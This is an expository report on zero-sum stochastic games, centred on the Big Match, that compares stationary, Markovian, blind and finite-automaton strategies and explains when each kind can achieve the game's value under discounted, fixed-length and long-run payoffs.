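# How simple can a good strategy be? Stationary, Markovian, blind and automaton strategies in repeated and stochastic games

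## What game is being played, and what counts as playing well?

A stochastic game is played in stages, and at each stage it is in one of several states. The players know the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions together determine that stage's payoff and the probability of each state at the next stage. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, consider it the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it for situations in which present choices change future circumstances, so a player has to weigh an action's immediate payoff against its effect on the player's later position.

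In principle, a player in a long game can let every choice depend on the full record of play. Part of the theory concerns how much of that record a player needs. This matters most when the two players have exactly opposed interests, because the opponent will then exploit any weakness that a short memory leaves open. In these zero-sum games, whatever one player gains at a stage, the other loses, so a single number per stage gives both payoffs. Player 1 wants that number to be high and Player 2, the opponent, wants it to be low. There are finitely many states and actions.

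The simplest case has only one state. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, begins with a guessing game called Odd and Even. Player 1 hides some pebbles, and Player 2 guesses whether their number is odd or even. Player 1 scores 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. By choosing odd or even with a fair coin, Player 1 makes the expected score 1/2 whatever the guess, and Player 2 can hold it to 1/2 by guessing with a fair coin. If they repeat the game a thousand times, each can toss afresh at every stage and lose nothing by forgetting the past, since no stage affects the next.

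In an absorbing game, a single choice can have permanent consequences. A state is absorbing if play never leaves it once it enters, and an absorbing game is a stochastic game in which every state but one is absorbing. Each absorbing state has a fixed payoff, which Player 1 receives at every later stage whatever the players do. The state therefore changes at most once, and until then the players face the same table of choices at every stage.

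### The Big Match

The best-known absorbing game is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Player 1 chooses a row, Player 2 a column, and the entry is the payoff to Player 1. A star means the game moves to an absorbing state with that payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

As long as Player 1 chooses Bottom, Player 1 receives 0 at each stage where Player 2 chooses Left and 1 at each stage where Player 2 chooses Right. The first time Player 1 chooses Top, Player 1's payoff is fixed from that stage on. It is 1 if Player 2 chose Left at that stage and 0 if Player 2 chose Right.

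*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) describes the same game as one in which Player 1 tries to predict Player 2's choice and earns a point for each correct prediction. Playing Bottom predicts "Right", and Player 1 may do this any number of times. Playing Top predicts "Left", which Player 1 can do only once, because the result fixes the payoff at every later stage.

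Suppose that at stage 1 Player 1 chooses Bottom and Player 2 chooses Right, so the payoff is 1. At stages 2 and 3 Player 1 chooses Bottom and Player 2 chooses Left, so the payoff is 0 each time. Player 1 now suspects that Player 2 has settled on Left, and chooses Top at stage 4. If Player 2 chooses Left again, Player 1 gets 1 at this stage and every later one, and the average over the first hundred stages is 0.98. If Player 2 has switched to Right, the payoff is 0 from stage 4 onwards and the average is 0.01.

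Both players take risks in this game. Left is the attractive column for Player 2 while Player 1 keeps choosing Bottom, but Player 2 loses the rest of the game if Player 1 plays Top against it. Player 1 can punish Left only by playing Top, and loses the rest of the game if Player 2 plays Right at that stage. Since the players act simultaneously, Player 1 cannot see Left before responding to it in the same stage.

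### Histories, strategies and guarantees

The history at a given stage is the list of all past states and actions, together with the current state. Both players observe all of it. A behaviour strategy, or simply a strategy, assigns to every possible history the probabilities with which the player chooses each action. With a mixed strategy, the player instead randomly selects a complete deterministic plan once, before play begins, and then follows it. Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that, by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, the two kinds of strategy are equivalent when they may use the whole history. For each strategy of one kind, there is one of the other kind that produces the same probability distribution over plays against every opponent.

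In the Big Match, the only histories that matter to Player 1 are those in which the game is still open. Player 1 has chosen Bottom at every stage of these histories, so they differ only in their sequence of Lefts and Rights. A strategy of Player 1 gives, for each such sequence, the probability of Top at the next stage. After twenty stages there are 2²⁰ sequences, more than a million, and an unrestricted strategy may treat each of them differently.

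Theorists judge Player 1's strategy in a zero-sum game by its guarantee, the expected payoff it secures against every strategy of Player 2, including one designed with full knowledge of Player 1's rule. Player 2 knows the probabilities Player 1 uses but not the outcome of the next random draw. Always choosing Bottom, for instance, guarantees 0, because Player 2 can always choose Left. Choosing Top at the first stage also guarantees 0, because Player 2 can start with Right.

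Likewise, a strategy for Player 2 guarantees an upper bound on the expected payoff. The game has a value v if, for every ε > 0, Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v − ε and Player 2 has one that guarantees at most v + ε. Such strategies are called ε-optimal.

### Three ways of adding up the payoffs

What counts as playing well depends on how the stage payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, … are combined into a single number. There are three usual ways to combine them, and what Player 1 must do to play well differs greatly between them.

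Shapley's own model discounts the future. With a discount rate λ between 0 and 1, the payoff of the whole game is

λr₁ + λ(1 − λ)r₂ + λ(1 − λ)²r₃ + …

The weights add up to 1, so a constant payoff of 1/2 per stage is worth 1/2. A small λ describes a patient player. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, point out that λ can also be interpreted as the probability that the game stops after each stage. With λ = 0.01, play then lasts a hundred stages on average. The number of remaining stages has the same probability distribution at every stage the players reach, which simplifies the analysis.

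A second possibility is to fix the number of stages n in advance, tell the players, and take the average of the n payoffs. A sensible player then takes account of how many stages remain.

The third criterion applies to long games whose length the players do not know. Let v be the value of the game. A strategy is uniformly ε-optimal for Player 1 if there is some number n₀ such that, in every game of n₀ or more stages and against every strategy of Player 2, the expected average payoff is at least v − ε. Player 1 must commit to the strategy before the length of the game and Player 2's reply are chosen.

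Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, announced that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value in this demanding sense. They compared their theorem with a weaker one that C. Monash had found independently, in which the number of stages Player 1 must wait may depend on the opponent's strategy. The weaker guarantee does not protect Player 1 in a game of any given length, because the wait against some opponents may be longer than the game.

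We can also evaluate the infinite play directly, but the running average may not converge. If Player 1 always chooses Bottom while Player 2 alternates between Left and Right in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … stages, the average keeps oscillating between about 1/3 and 2/3. The cautious convention is to evaluate Player 1's payoff by the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which is 1/3 here. Mertens and Neyman's strategies are also ε-optimal by this measure. The rest of this report is mainly about uniformly ε-optimal strategies.

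### Why an unknown length is harder

The Big Match has value 1/2 under all three criteria, so they differ only in what Player 1 must do to secure it. When the length is known, Player 1 can use a simple rule given by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman in their paper on the clock and the bit of memory: with k stages left, choose Top with probability 1/(k + 1). In a game of nine stages this means 1/10 at the first stage, 1/9 at the second if play is still open, and so on up to 1/2 at the last. Each stage therefore has the same overall chance, 1/10, of being the one at which Player 1 makes the risky choice of Top, and there is a 1/10 chance that Player 1 never does.

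Player 1 must know the game's length to spread the chance of playing Top evenly across the stages. Suppose Player 1 follows the nine-stage recipe but the game runs for 999 stages. Player 1 will play Top within the first nine stages with probability 9/10. If the opponent always chooses Right, every payoff after that is 0, so Player 1's expected average payoff is about 0.1 at most. The opposite mistake is even worse. The 999-stage recipe gives Top a chance of only 1/1000 at each stage, so if the game ends after nine stages and the opponent has always chosen Left, Player 1's expected average is 0.005.

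Discounting raises the same difficulty in another form. In the λ-discounted game, it is optimal for Player 1 to play Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025, *Playing against a stationary opponent*). Player 1 can follow this rule without knowing the stage number, but must know λ.

Player 1 also cannot secure exactly 1/2 without knowing the length of the game. To do so in a game of n stages, Player 1 must play Top at stage 1 with probability exactly 1/(n + 1), but a game of n + 1 stages requires 1/(n + 2), so no single strategy works for both. The definition therefore allows an error ε, and we look for strategies that come close to the value in all long games at once.

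### Player 2's coin, and Player 1's problem

The unknown length is no problem for Player 2, who can choose Left or Right by tossing a fair coin at every stage. While Player 1 stays with Bottom, each stage pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. When Player 1 chooses Top, that stage and all later ones pay 1, or they all pay 0, again with equal probability. The expected payoff is therefore 1/2 at every stage, whatever Player 1 does, so any weighted average of the stages is also 1/2 in expectation. As Hansen and colleagues observe, Player 2 can do this without knowing the history, the stage number or the length of the game.

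Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, gives a short proof that Player 2 cannot do better with a cleverer strategy. Given any strategy of Player 2, Player 1 can calculate the probability of Left at each stage, assuming Player 1 keeps choosing Bottom. If that probability never exceeds 1/2, Player 1 can choose Bottom forever and expect at least 1/2 at every stage. If it does exceed 1/2 at some stage, Player 1 chooses Bottom until the first such stage and then chooses Top. The expected payoff is then at least 1/2 at each stage before the switch and more than 1/2 at each stage from the switch onwards.

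In this argument, Player 1 replies to a strategy that Player 2 has already fixed. This establishes what Player 2 can achieve, but not what Player 1 can guarantee when Player 2 is the one replying. Unlike Odd and Even, this game is not symmetric. Tossing a fair coin at every stage works well for Player 2 but very badly for Player 1, because Player 2 can choose Right every time, and the coin will soon come up Top and fix the payoff at 0.

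*On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (Vrieze and Thuijsman, 1989) recounts that Gillette left it unclear whether the game had a long-run value. The question stayed open for eleven years, until David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that it does. They gave Player 1 a strategy that adjusts the probability of Top to the opponent's past choices and comes within any chosen ε of 1/2. Player 1 can nearly match what Player 2 gets by tossing a coin, but has to watch the opponent to do so. This raises the question of how little of the past Player 1 can use and still come close to the value.

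## What may each kind of strategy remember, and which classes contain which?

Limiting a player's memory means limiting which histories the player may treat differently. In each of the four classes defined here, which follow Grand-Clément and Vieille, Player 1 must choose actions with the same probabilities after many different histories.

A strategy is stationary if the probability of each action depends only on the current state, so Player 1 uses the same lottery over actions every time play is in a given state. In the Big Match, only the open state offers a real choice, so a stationary strategy is given by a single number, the probability of playing Top.

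A strategy is Markovian if the probabilities it assigns to actions depend only on the current state and the stage number. In the Big Match, such a strategy is a sequence p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where pₜ is the probability of playing Top at stage t if play is still open. The nine-stage sequence 1/10, 1/9, …, 1/2 is a Markovian strategy.

A strategy is blind if its odds do not depend on Player 2's past actions. Player 1 may still use everything else in the history: the stage number, the past and present states, and Player 1's own past actions.

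A finite automaton keeps a summary of the past in a fixed number of memory states. It consists of four things, (K, μ₀, π, f):

- K is a finite set of memory states, and the size of the automaton is the number of its elements;
- μ₀ is the probability distribution of the initial memory state;
- π is the update rule, which gives the odds of each next memory state from the current memory state and the actions that both players have just chosen;
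- f is the action rule, which gives the odds of each action from the current memory state.

Before stage 1, Player 1 draws a memory state from μ₀. At every stage, Player 1 draws an action using f, observes Player 2's action, and draws the next memory state using π. Neither f nor π depends on the stage number. When the game has several states that matter, both may also depend on the state of the game. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) defines the automaton in this wider form, which computer scientists call a stochastic Mealy machine.

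An automaton is autonomous if its update rule ignores both players' actions. Its memory then moves from state to state either at random or in a fixed order.

An automaton also determines a behaviour strategy. The probability that it plays Top after a given history is the average of the probabilities that f gives to Top in each memory state, weighted by the probability that the automaton is in that state after that history. All four classes are therefore families of behaviour strategies, so we can ask which contain which.

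### One memory state, with or without a clock

In "The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory", Hansen and colleagues describe three of the classes in a common form. In what they call a memory-based strategy, the probability of each action depends on the stage number, the state of the game and a memory state. The probability of each next memory state depends on the stage number, the current memory state and what has just happened in the game. They restrict this form in two independent ways, by limiting the number of memory states or by removing the stage number from both rules.

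A strategy with a single memory state is Markovian, because only the stage number and the state of the game can affect the action. If the player also has no clock, only the state of the game can, and the strategy is stationary. An automaton can have any finite number of memory states but has no clock. If the number of memory states can be infinite, Player 1 can use a separate one for every history, so every strategy is memory-based.

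In their later paper on public memory, Hansen and colleagues describe stationary and Markovian strategies as strategies without memory. This convention does not count the clock as memory. A player who had to keep track of the stage number unaided would need n memory states to get through n stages, while an automaton has the same number of states however long the game lasts. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, do treat the clock, which they call a step counter, as a kind of memory. The opponent always knows its value, because it goes up by one after every round.

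Blindness restricts the information that goes into a strategy's memory but not the size of that memory, so it does not fit on a scale of memory size. A blind strategy may need unlimited memory, since it can depend on the whole record of Player 1's own actions.

### Differences in terminology, and what the states reveal

Other authors use these words differently. Economists often call a strategy "Markov" when it depends only on the current state, which this report calls "stationary". Kiefer and colleagues use "Markov" as this report does, for a strategy with a step counter and no other memory, but they call a strategy that depends only on the state "memoryless" or "positional". They avoid "stationary" because some authors call a strategy "stationary ε-optimal" only if it is ε-optimal from every starting state. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019), an "autonomous" strategy is one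 whose actions do not respond to the opponent's, which corresponds to "blind" here and covers far more than autonomous automata.

Which strategies belong to each class also depends on how the game's states are defined. Suppose a game has two states, and play moves to the first whenever Player 2 chooses Left and to the second whenever Player 2 chooses Right. A stationary strategy can then copy Player 2's last action by responding to the current state. This strategy is also blind by the definition above, because it never consults the record of Player 2's actions, even though Player 1 learns those actions from the states.

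Kiefer and colleagues discuss a more elaborate Big Match with a separate state for every integer. As long as Player 1 makes the safe choice, the state number goes up by one when Player 2 takes the action against which the risky choice would have won, and down by one otherwise. The current number therefore shows how much more often Player 2 has taken one action than the other. Player 1 can make the risky choice with a probability that depends only on this number and rises with it. For any positive integer N, a strategy of this form wins with probability at least N/(2N + 2), which approaches the game's value of 1/2 as N grows. The strategy can be stationary because the state records the balance of Player 2's past actions, which Player 1 would have to remember in the ordinary Big Match.

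In a game with only one state, the state gives Player 1 no information, so the classes differ only in what Player 1 remembers. For example, Player 1 might choose Top or Bottom and Player 2 Left or Right at every stage of an unending game, with any payoffs. After twenty stages there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about a trillion. A blind strategy can distinguish about a million cases, one for each sequence of Player 1's own actions. A Markovian strategy has one probability of Top for stage 21, whatever has happened, and a stationary strategy has the same probability at every stage.

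Main and Randour call two strategies outcome-equivalent if they give the same probability distribution over plays against every strategy of the opponent. Outcome-equivalent strategies can differ after histories that they never produce. For example, if Player 1's strategy always plays Bottom, it may contain any instruction for what to do after Player 1 has played Top. In the comparisons below, an automaton or a lottery belongs to a class if it is outcome-equivalent to a member of that class.

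### The inclusions

Every stationary strategy is Markovian, because a Markovian strategy can depend on the stage number but doesn't have to. Every stationary strategy is also an autonomous automaton with one memory state, whose action rule gives the strategy's fixed probabilities.

Every Markovian strategy is blind, since the stage number does not depend on Player 2's actions.

Autonomous automata are also blind, but this needs proof because Player 2's actions could in principle affect what the history shows about the current memory state. The memory states follow a random course that neither player can influence, and each action of Player 1 depends only on the memory state at that stage. The probability that Player 1 plays a given sequence of actions is therefore the same whatever Player 2 does. The probability of Top at the next stage is the probability of Player 1's past actions followed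 by Top, divided by the probability of those past actions alone, and neither of these depends on Player 2's actions.

By the same calculation, the odds can depend on Player 1's own past actions. The automaton's updates don't depend on those actions, but the actions are evidence about which memory state the automaton has reached.

Conversely, if a finite automaton plays a blind strategy, some autonomous automaton plays it too. Since Player 2's actions don't affect the odds of Player 1's actions, we can rewrite the update rule as if Player 2 had always chosen Left, without changing Player 1's behaviour. To remove the dependence on Player 1's own actions, let each new memory state be a pair of an old memory state and the action Player 1 is about to play. The new automaton plays the action in the pair, draws the next old memory state by the old update rule, draws an action for it by the old action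 rule, and moves to the resulting pair. The memory state now holds everything the update needs, so the automaton does not need to observe any actions. With two actions, this at most doubles the number of memory states. In a one-state game, the blind strategies that finite automata can play are therefore exactly those that autonomous automata can play.

### Markovian strategies that no automaton can play

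The strategy that plays Top at square-numbered stages (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and Bottom at all others is Markovian, and its probability of playing Top at each stage is either 0 or 1.

Suppose an automaton with three memory states could play the plan, and let Player 2 always choose Left. The plan requires Bottom at stages 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Top at stage 9. Take any sequence of memory states that occurs with positive probability. The automaton has only three memory states, so it must be in the same one at two of the four Bottom stages, say stages 5 and 7. The states that follow stage 5 lead to Top four stages later. Because the automaton's rules do not use the stage number, it has a positive probability of going through the same states after stage 7 and playing Top at stage 11, where the plan requires Bottom because 11 is not a square.

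The argument works for an automaton of any size. Between m² and (m + 1)² there are 2m stages that require Bottom. For large enough m, this is more than the number of memory states, so two of these stages, i < j, share a memory state. The automaton then has a positive probability of playing Top at stage (m + 1)² + (j − i). This stage is never a square, because j − i is less than 2m and the next square comes 2m + 3 stages after (m + 1)². Random updates do not help, because the plan allows no chance of error, however small.

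No finite automaton can follow the plan, because the gaps between its Tops keep growing. A finite automaton can follow a plan that repeats. To alternate between Top and Bottom, for example, it needs two memory states, one for each action, and switches between them after every stage. Alternation is also Markovian, since Player 1 can play Top at odd stages and Bottom at even ones. But it is not stationary, because a stationary strategy in a one-state game plays Top with the same probability at every stage. The strategies that are both Markovian and automata therefore include more than the stationary ones. Any Markovian strategy whose probabilities eventually repeat in a cycle is an automaton, because a finite number of memory states is enough to count through the opening stages and then around the cycle.

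### Automata that are not Markovian

Grand-Clément and Vieille give an example of an automaton for Player 1 with two memory states, Top and Bottom. It starts in either with probability 1/2 and, at each stage, plays the action with the same name as its current memory state. From Top, it stays or moves to Bottom with equal probability. Once in Bottom, it stays there. The automaton is autonomous because its updates depend only on the current memory state and chance.

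No Markovian strategy behaves like this. Under a Markovian strategy in a one-state game, Player 1 draws each action separately, with odds fixed in advance, so the actions at different stages are independent. The automaton plays Top with probability 1/2 at stage 1 and 1/4 at stage 2. A Markovian strategy with those probabilities would play Bottom and then Top with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, whereas the automaton never plays Top after Bottom.

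A Markovian strategy can match the automaton's chance of Top at each stage by playing Top with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Both strategies then play Top once on average over the whole game. But the probability of never playing Top is 1/2 for the automaton and only about 0.29 for the Markovian strategy, the product of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. This difference can affect the payoff when a single Top can have permanent consequences.

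Both strategies are still blind. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, can be adapted to give an automaton that is not. It cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studies automata of this general form, in which the next memory state depends on the current one and on the opponent's last move. In our one-state game, Player 1 can start with Bottom, then play Top after every Left and Bottom after every Right. This strategy needs only two memory states, one for each action. It is not blind, because Player 1's action at stage 2 depends on Player 2's action at stage 1. It is not Markovian either, since all Markovian strategies in this game are blind.

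Tit-for-tat uses only the last stage, but an automaton's memory need not be limited to recent events. With two memory states, Player 1 can play Bottom until Player 2 first chooses Left and then play Top forever, so a single Left affects every later stage. This distinguishes automata from strategies with bounded recall, which depend only on a fixed number of the most recent stages.

### Kuhn's theorem and the blind strategies

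Kuhn's theorem, by which mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent, depends on perfect recall. A player has perfect recall if, at every move, they remember everything they knew and every choice they made at earlier moves. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state Kuhn's 1953 result that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. They point out that textbooks usually prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, although Kuhn also proved that it is necessary. For games that never end, Renault refers to a 1964 version by Robert Aumann.

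With perfect recall, we can convert a lottery over deterministic plans into a behaviour strategy, and vice versa. Suppose Player 1 has drawn a plan by lottery, and an observer who knows the lottery but not the result watches the game. At each stage, the observer can rule out the plans that would have made a different choice from one Player 1 has already made. The behaviour strategy plays Top with the probability that the drawn plan prescribes Top at that stage, given that it has not been ruled out. To convert a behaviour strategy into a lottery, Player 1 can make all its random draws before play, one for each history that might arise. Together, the results form a deterministic plan.

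A player can have perfect recall without observing everything. Main and Randour stress this difference between perfect recall and perfect information, and it makes Kuhn's theorem useful for blind strategies. A Player 1 who never observes Player 2's actions but remembers all of his or her own has perfect recall. In a one-state game, this player's strategies are exactly the blind ones, so by Kuhn's theorem each is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic blind plans.

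These plans have a very simple form. A deterministic blind plan fixes the action at stage 1. The action at stage 2 may depend on the action at stage 1, but the plan has already fixed that, so it fixes the second action too, and likewise every later one. The plan is just a sequence of actions, such as Top, Bottom, Bottom, Top, …. In a one-state game, therefore, a blind strategy is a lottery over fixed action sequences. The probability that it gives to the opening actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is

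P(a₁, …, aₙ) = σ(a₁) × σ(a₂ | a₁) × … × σ(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where σ(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) is the probability of action aₜ after Player 1's earlier actions. Conversely, any lottery over sequences gives a blind strategy, because we can recover each σ from P by division.

The automaton that tosses a coin until Bottom comes up is equivalent to a lottery that plays Bottom for ever with probability 1/2, Top once and then Bottom for ever with probability 1/4, Top twice and then Bottom for ever with probability 1/8, and so on. After one Top, the sequences that remain possible have total probability 1/2, and those with a second Top have total probability 1/4. The conditional probability of another Top is therefore 1/2, the same as in the automaton's coin toss.

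Every fixed sequence of actions is a Markovian strategy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. So in a one-state game, Player 1 can carry out any blind strategy by choosing a deterministic Markovian strategy at random before play and then following it. Markovian strategies correspond only to the blind strategies whose actions at different stages are independent. Stationary strategies must also use the same probabilities at every stage. An autonomous automaton can correlate actions across stages, but only through a memory with finitely many states.

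Kuhn's converse accounts for the missing correlation. A player who knows only the stage number does not remember their own past actions, and so lacks perfect recall. Suppose this player wants to play Top at both of the first two stages with probability 1/2 and Bottom at both with probability 1/2. One coin toss before play is enough if the player remembers the result, but at stage 2 a Markovian player cannot tell from the stage number how the coin fell. If the player tosses a new coin at each stage, the two actions will differ half the time. A blind player can work out the result of the first toss by recalling the action at stage 1.

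A similar lottery gives a blind strategy that is neither Markovian nor an automaton. Before play, Player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between the square-number plan and playing Bottom at every stage. The strategy is blind because Player 1 ignores Player 2's actions. It is not Markovian, because Player 1 plays Top at stage 4 if and only if Player 1 played Top at stage 1, and each happens with probability 1/2. No automaton can play it, because after playing Top at stage 1 the automaton would have to follow the square-number plan without error, which the earlier argument about repeated memory states rules out. As a behaviour strategy, the lottery needs only one random draw, which picks the action at stage 1. Afterwards, Player 1 plays Top at the square-numbered stages if the first action was Top, and Bottom at every stage if it was not.

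The mixed strategy that Kuhn's theorem provides may be much more complicated than the behaviour strategy it replaces. Tossing a fair coin at every stage to choose between Top and Bottom requires only one memory state. Main and Randour observe that an equivalent mixed strategy has to randomise over infinitely many action sequences, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. In fact, almost all of them do. There are only countably many deterministic finite automata, and each produces a single sequence against an opponent who always chooses Left. The coin tosses have probability zero of producing any sequence on a countable list. Kuhn's equivalence therefore fails if both kinds of strategy are limited to finite memory.

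### The classes in the Big Match

Some of these differences disappear in the Big Match. While the game is open, Player 1 has played only Bottom, so the record of Player 1's own actions gives no information beyond the stage number. Every blind strategy therefore gives the same payoffs as some Markovian strategy. For example, the coin-until-Bottom automaton is equivalent to tossing a coin at stage 1 and then always playing Bottom, because the first Top ends the game. Blind strategies can do more than Markovian ones in absorbing games that may stay open after Player 1 plays Top, since Player 1's record can then vary.

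For a one-state game, where all the differences remain, the classes compare as follows.

| Class | What the next action may depend on | Other classes that contain it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Nothing | All of them | A fair coin at every stage |
| Markovian | The stage number | Blind | Top exactly at the square-numbered stages; no automaton plays this |
| Autonomous automaton | One of finitely many memory states, with updates that ignore both players' actions | Automaton, blind | A fair coin until Bottom comes up, then Bottom for ever; not Markovian |
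| Automaton | One of finitely many memory states, with updates that may use both players' actions | None | Tit-for-tat; not blind |
| Blind | The stage number and Player 1's own past actions | None | One coin toss between the square-number plan and permanent Bottom; neither Markovian nor an automaton |

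## When is a stationary or a Markovian strategy enough?

Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a value, and that both players have optimal stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. The past can be ignored because every time play reaches a given state, the same possible payoffs and transitions lie ahead, with the same relative weights.

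### Discounted games

A short proof of the theorem comes from Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*. Suppose we already knew the value w(z) of the game from each starting state z. We could then let these numbers stand in for everything after the current stage. For each pair of actions in state z, Player 1's payoff would be

λ × (stage payoff) + (1 − λ) × (expected w at the next state).

This is a one-stage game with a table of payoffs, and it has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem. If our numbers are right, the value of the table for state z must be w(z).

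Since w appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation, and it has exactly one solution. If two guesses at w differ by at most d in any state, the entries of the resulting tables differ by at most (1 − λ)d, and so do the values of the tables. Each recalculation multiplies this bound by 1 − λ, so repeated recalculation converges to the same solution from any first guess.

Suppose Player 1 fixes an optimal lottery for each state's table and uses it at every visit to that state. Let zₜ be the state at stage t. Whatever Player 2 does, the expected value of λrₜ + (1 − λ)w(zₜ₊₁) is at least w(zₜ). If we multiply this inequality by (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹ and sum over all stages, every w term except w(z₁) cancels, so Player 1's stationary strategy guarantees an expected discounted payoff of at least w(z₁). By the same argument, Player 2 has a stationary strategy that keeps this payoff to at most w(z₁).

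In the Big Match, the absorbing states are worth 1 and 0, so the only unknown is the value v of the open state. Its table is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | (1 − λ)v | λ + (1 − λ)v |

Top is better for Player 1 against Left, and Bottom is better against Right. Player 1's best probability p of Top makes the two columns equally good:

p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)v = (1 − p)(λ + (1 − λ)v).

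The terms in v cancel, leaving p = (1 − p)λ, so p = λ/(1 + λ). Either column then gives Player 1 (λ + (1 − λ)v)/(1 + λ). Setting this equal to v gives v = 1/2. With λ = 0.01, Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/101 at every stage.

### A known number of stages

When the players know the length of the game, the future changes from one visit to a state to the next because fewer stages remain. We can solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last stage. For the Big Match, counting total payoffs is easiest. With one stage left, Player 1 scores 1 for Top against Left or Bottom against Right and 0 otherwise, so choosing between Top and Bottom with a fair coin is optimal and the stage is worth 1/2.

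Suppose we have found that k − 1 remaining stages are worth (k − 1)/2 in total. With k stages left, the table is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k | 0 |
| **Bottom** | (k − 1)/2 | (k + 1)/2 |

Top against Left earns 1 at each of the k stages. Bottom earns 0 or 1 now and (k − 1)/2 later. The columns are equally good when

pk + (1 − p)(k − 1)/2 = (1 − p)(k + 1)/2,

which simplifies to pk = 1 − p, so p = 1/(k + 1). The k stages are then worth k/(k + 1) × (k + 1)/2 = k/2, and the induction can continue.

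The same procedure solves any finite stochastic game of known length. Each table depends only on the state and the number of stages left, so both players have optimal Markovian strategies.

### An uncertain length

A rule designed for one length can do badly at another, as the nine-stage rule showed. The table below shows the expected average payoff in games of other lengths when Player 1 uses either the discounted rule for λ = 0.01 or the rule for a 100-stage game. Under the second rule, Player 1 always chooses Bottom after stage 100.

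| Actual length | Discounted rule, always Left | Discounted rule, always Right | 100-stage rule, always Left | 100-stage rule, always Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Under both rules, Player 2 does well by playing Left in short games and Right in long ones. Changing the numbers does not help, because no Markovian strategy guarantees a positive amount in the long-run Big Match.

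*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) generalizes these facts to impatient valuations, which assign each stage a weight so that the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one stage to the next. Discounting and averaging over a fixed number of stages are both examples. The players have optimal Markovian strategies for any single impatient valuation that they know exactly. Markovian strategies may no longer be enough if the players know the valuation only approximately.

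Neyman measures the distance between two valuations by the largest difference between their weights at any stage. The averages over 100 and 1,000 stages are 0.009 apart, yet the optimal rule for 100 stages earns as little as 0.06 in the 1,000-stage game. For every ε > 0, Player 1 has a single strategy that is ε-optimal for all valuations in a sufficiently small neighbourhood, but that strategy may have to depend on the history of play. If play so far has gone well under some of the valuations, Player 1 can use later stages to protect the payoff under the others.

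### Long games in which stationary strategies suffice

In two classes of games, both players have optimal stationary strategies even when the payoff is the long-run average. Gillette considered both classes in 1957, in the work that introduced the Big Match.

In a game of perfect information, such as backgammon, at most one player has a real choice in each state. T. M. Liggett and S. A. Lippman proved in 1969 that both players in such a game have optimal stationary strategies that never randomise. Each one-stage table has a single row or column, so the player who chooses can pick the best entry. In every discounted game, the players therefore have optimal strategies among the finitely many deterministic stationary ones.

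For a fixed pair of these strategies, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. Two different ratios are equal for only finitely many λ, so the ranking of the payoffs stops changing once λ is small enough, and the same pair stays optimal for every smaller λ. Renault gives this argument for single-player games, where the result is due to Blackwell (1962). Vrieze shows in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* that a stationary strategy that is optimal for all small λ is also optimal for the long-run average. The Big Match has no such strategy, because the optimal probability λ/(1 + λ) changes with λ.

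A game is irreducible if play keeps returning to every state, whatever stationary strategies the players use. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (Hoffman and Karp, 1966) studies games that never end and gives a convergent algorithm for solving them. In the irreducible case, both players have optimal stationary strategies. We can find them by taking optimal strategies for smaller and smaller λ, choosing a sequence along which their probabilities converge, and using the limit. The limiting strategies are optimal because, in an irreducible game, the share of time that play spends in each state varies continuously with the players' probabilities, so a small change in strategy has a small effect on the long-run average.

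This continuity fails in the Big Match. As λ tends to 0, the probability of Top tends to 0, so in the limit Player 1 always chooses Bottom. If Player 2 always chooses Left, the long-run average is 1 for every positive probability of Top, but 0 when that probability is 0.

We can restore continuity by making the effects of Top temporary. Suppose that after each stage with a fixed payoff, including the stage at which Player 1 chooses Top, play returns to the open state with probability 1/100. Each Top then fixes the payoff for 100 stages on average. If Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/101 whenever the state is open, he also plays Bottom for an average of 100 open stages before the next Top. Against Left, Player 1 earns 0 during the stages of Bottom and 1 during the fixed stages. Against Right, these payoffs are reversed. The long-run average is 1/2 in both cases, and Player 2 has no better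 reply, because a stationary strategy always has a best reply that is deterministic and stationary.

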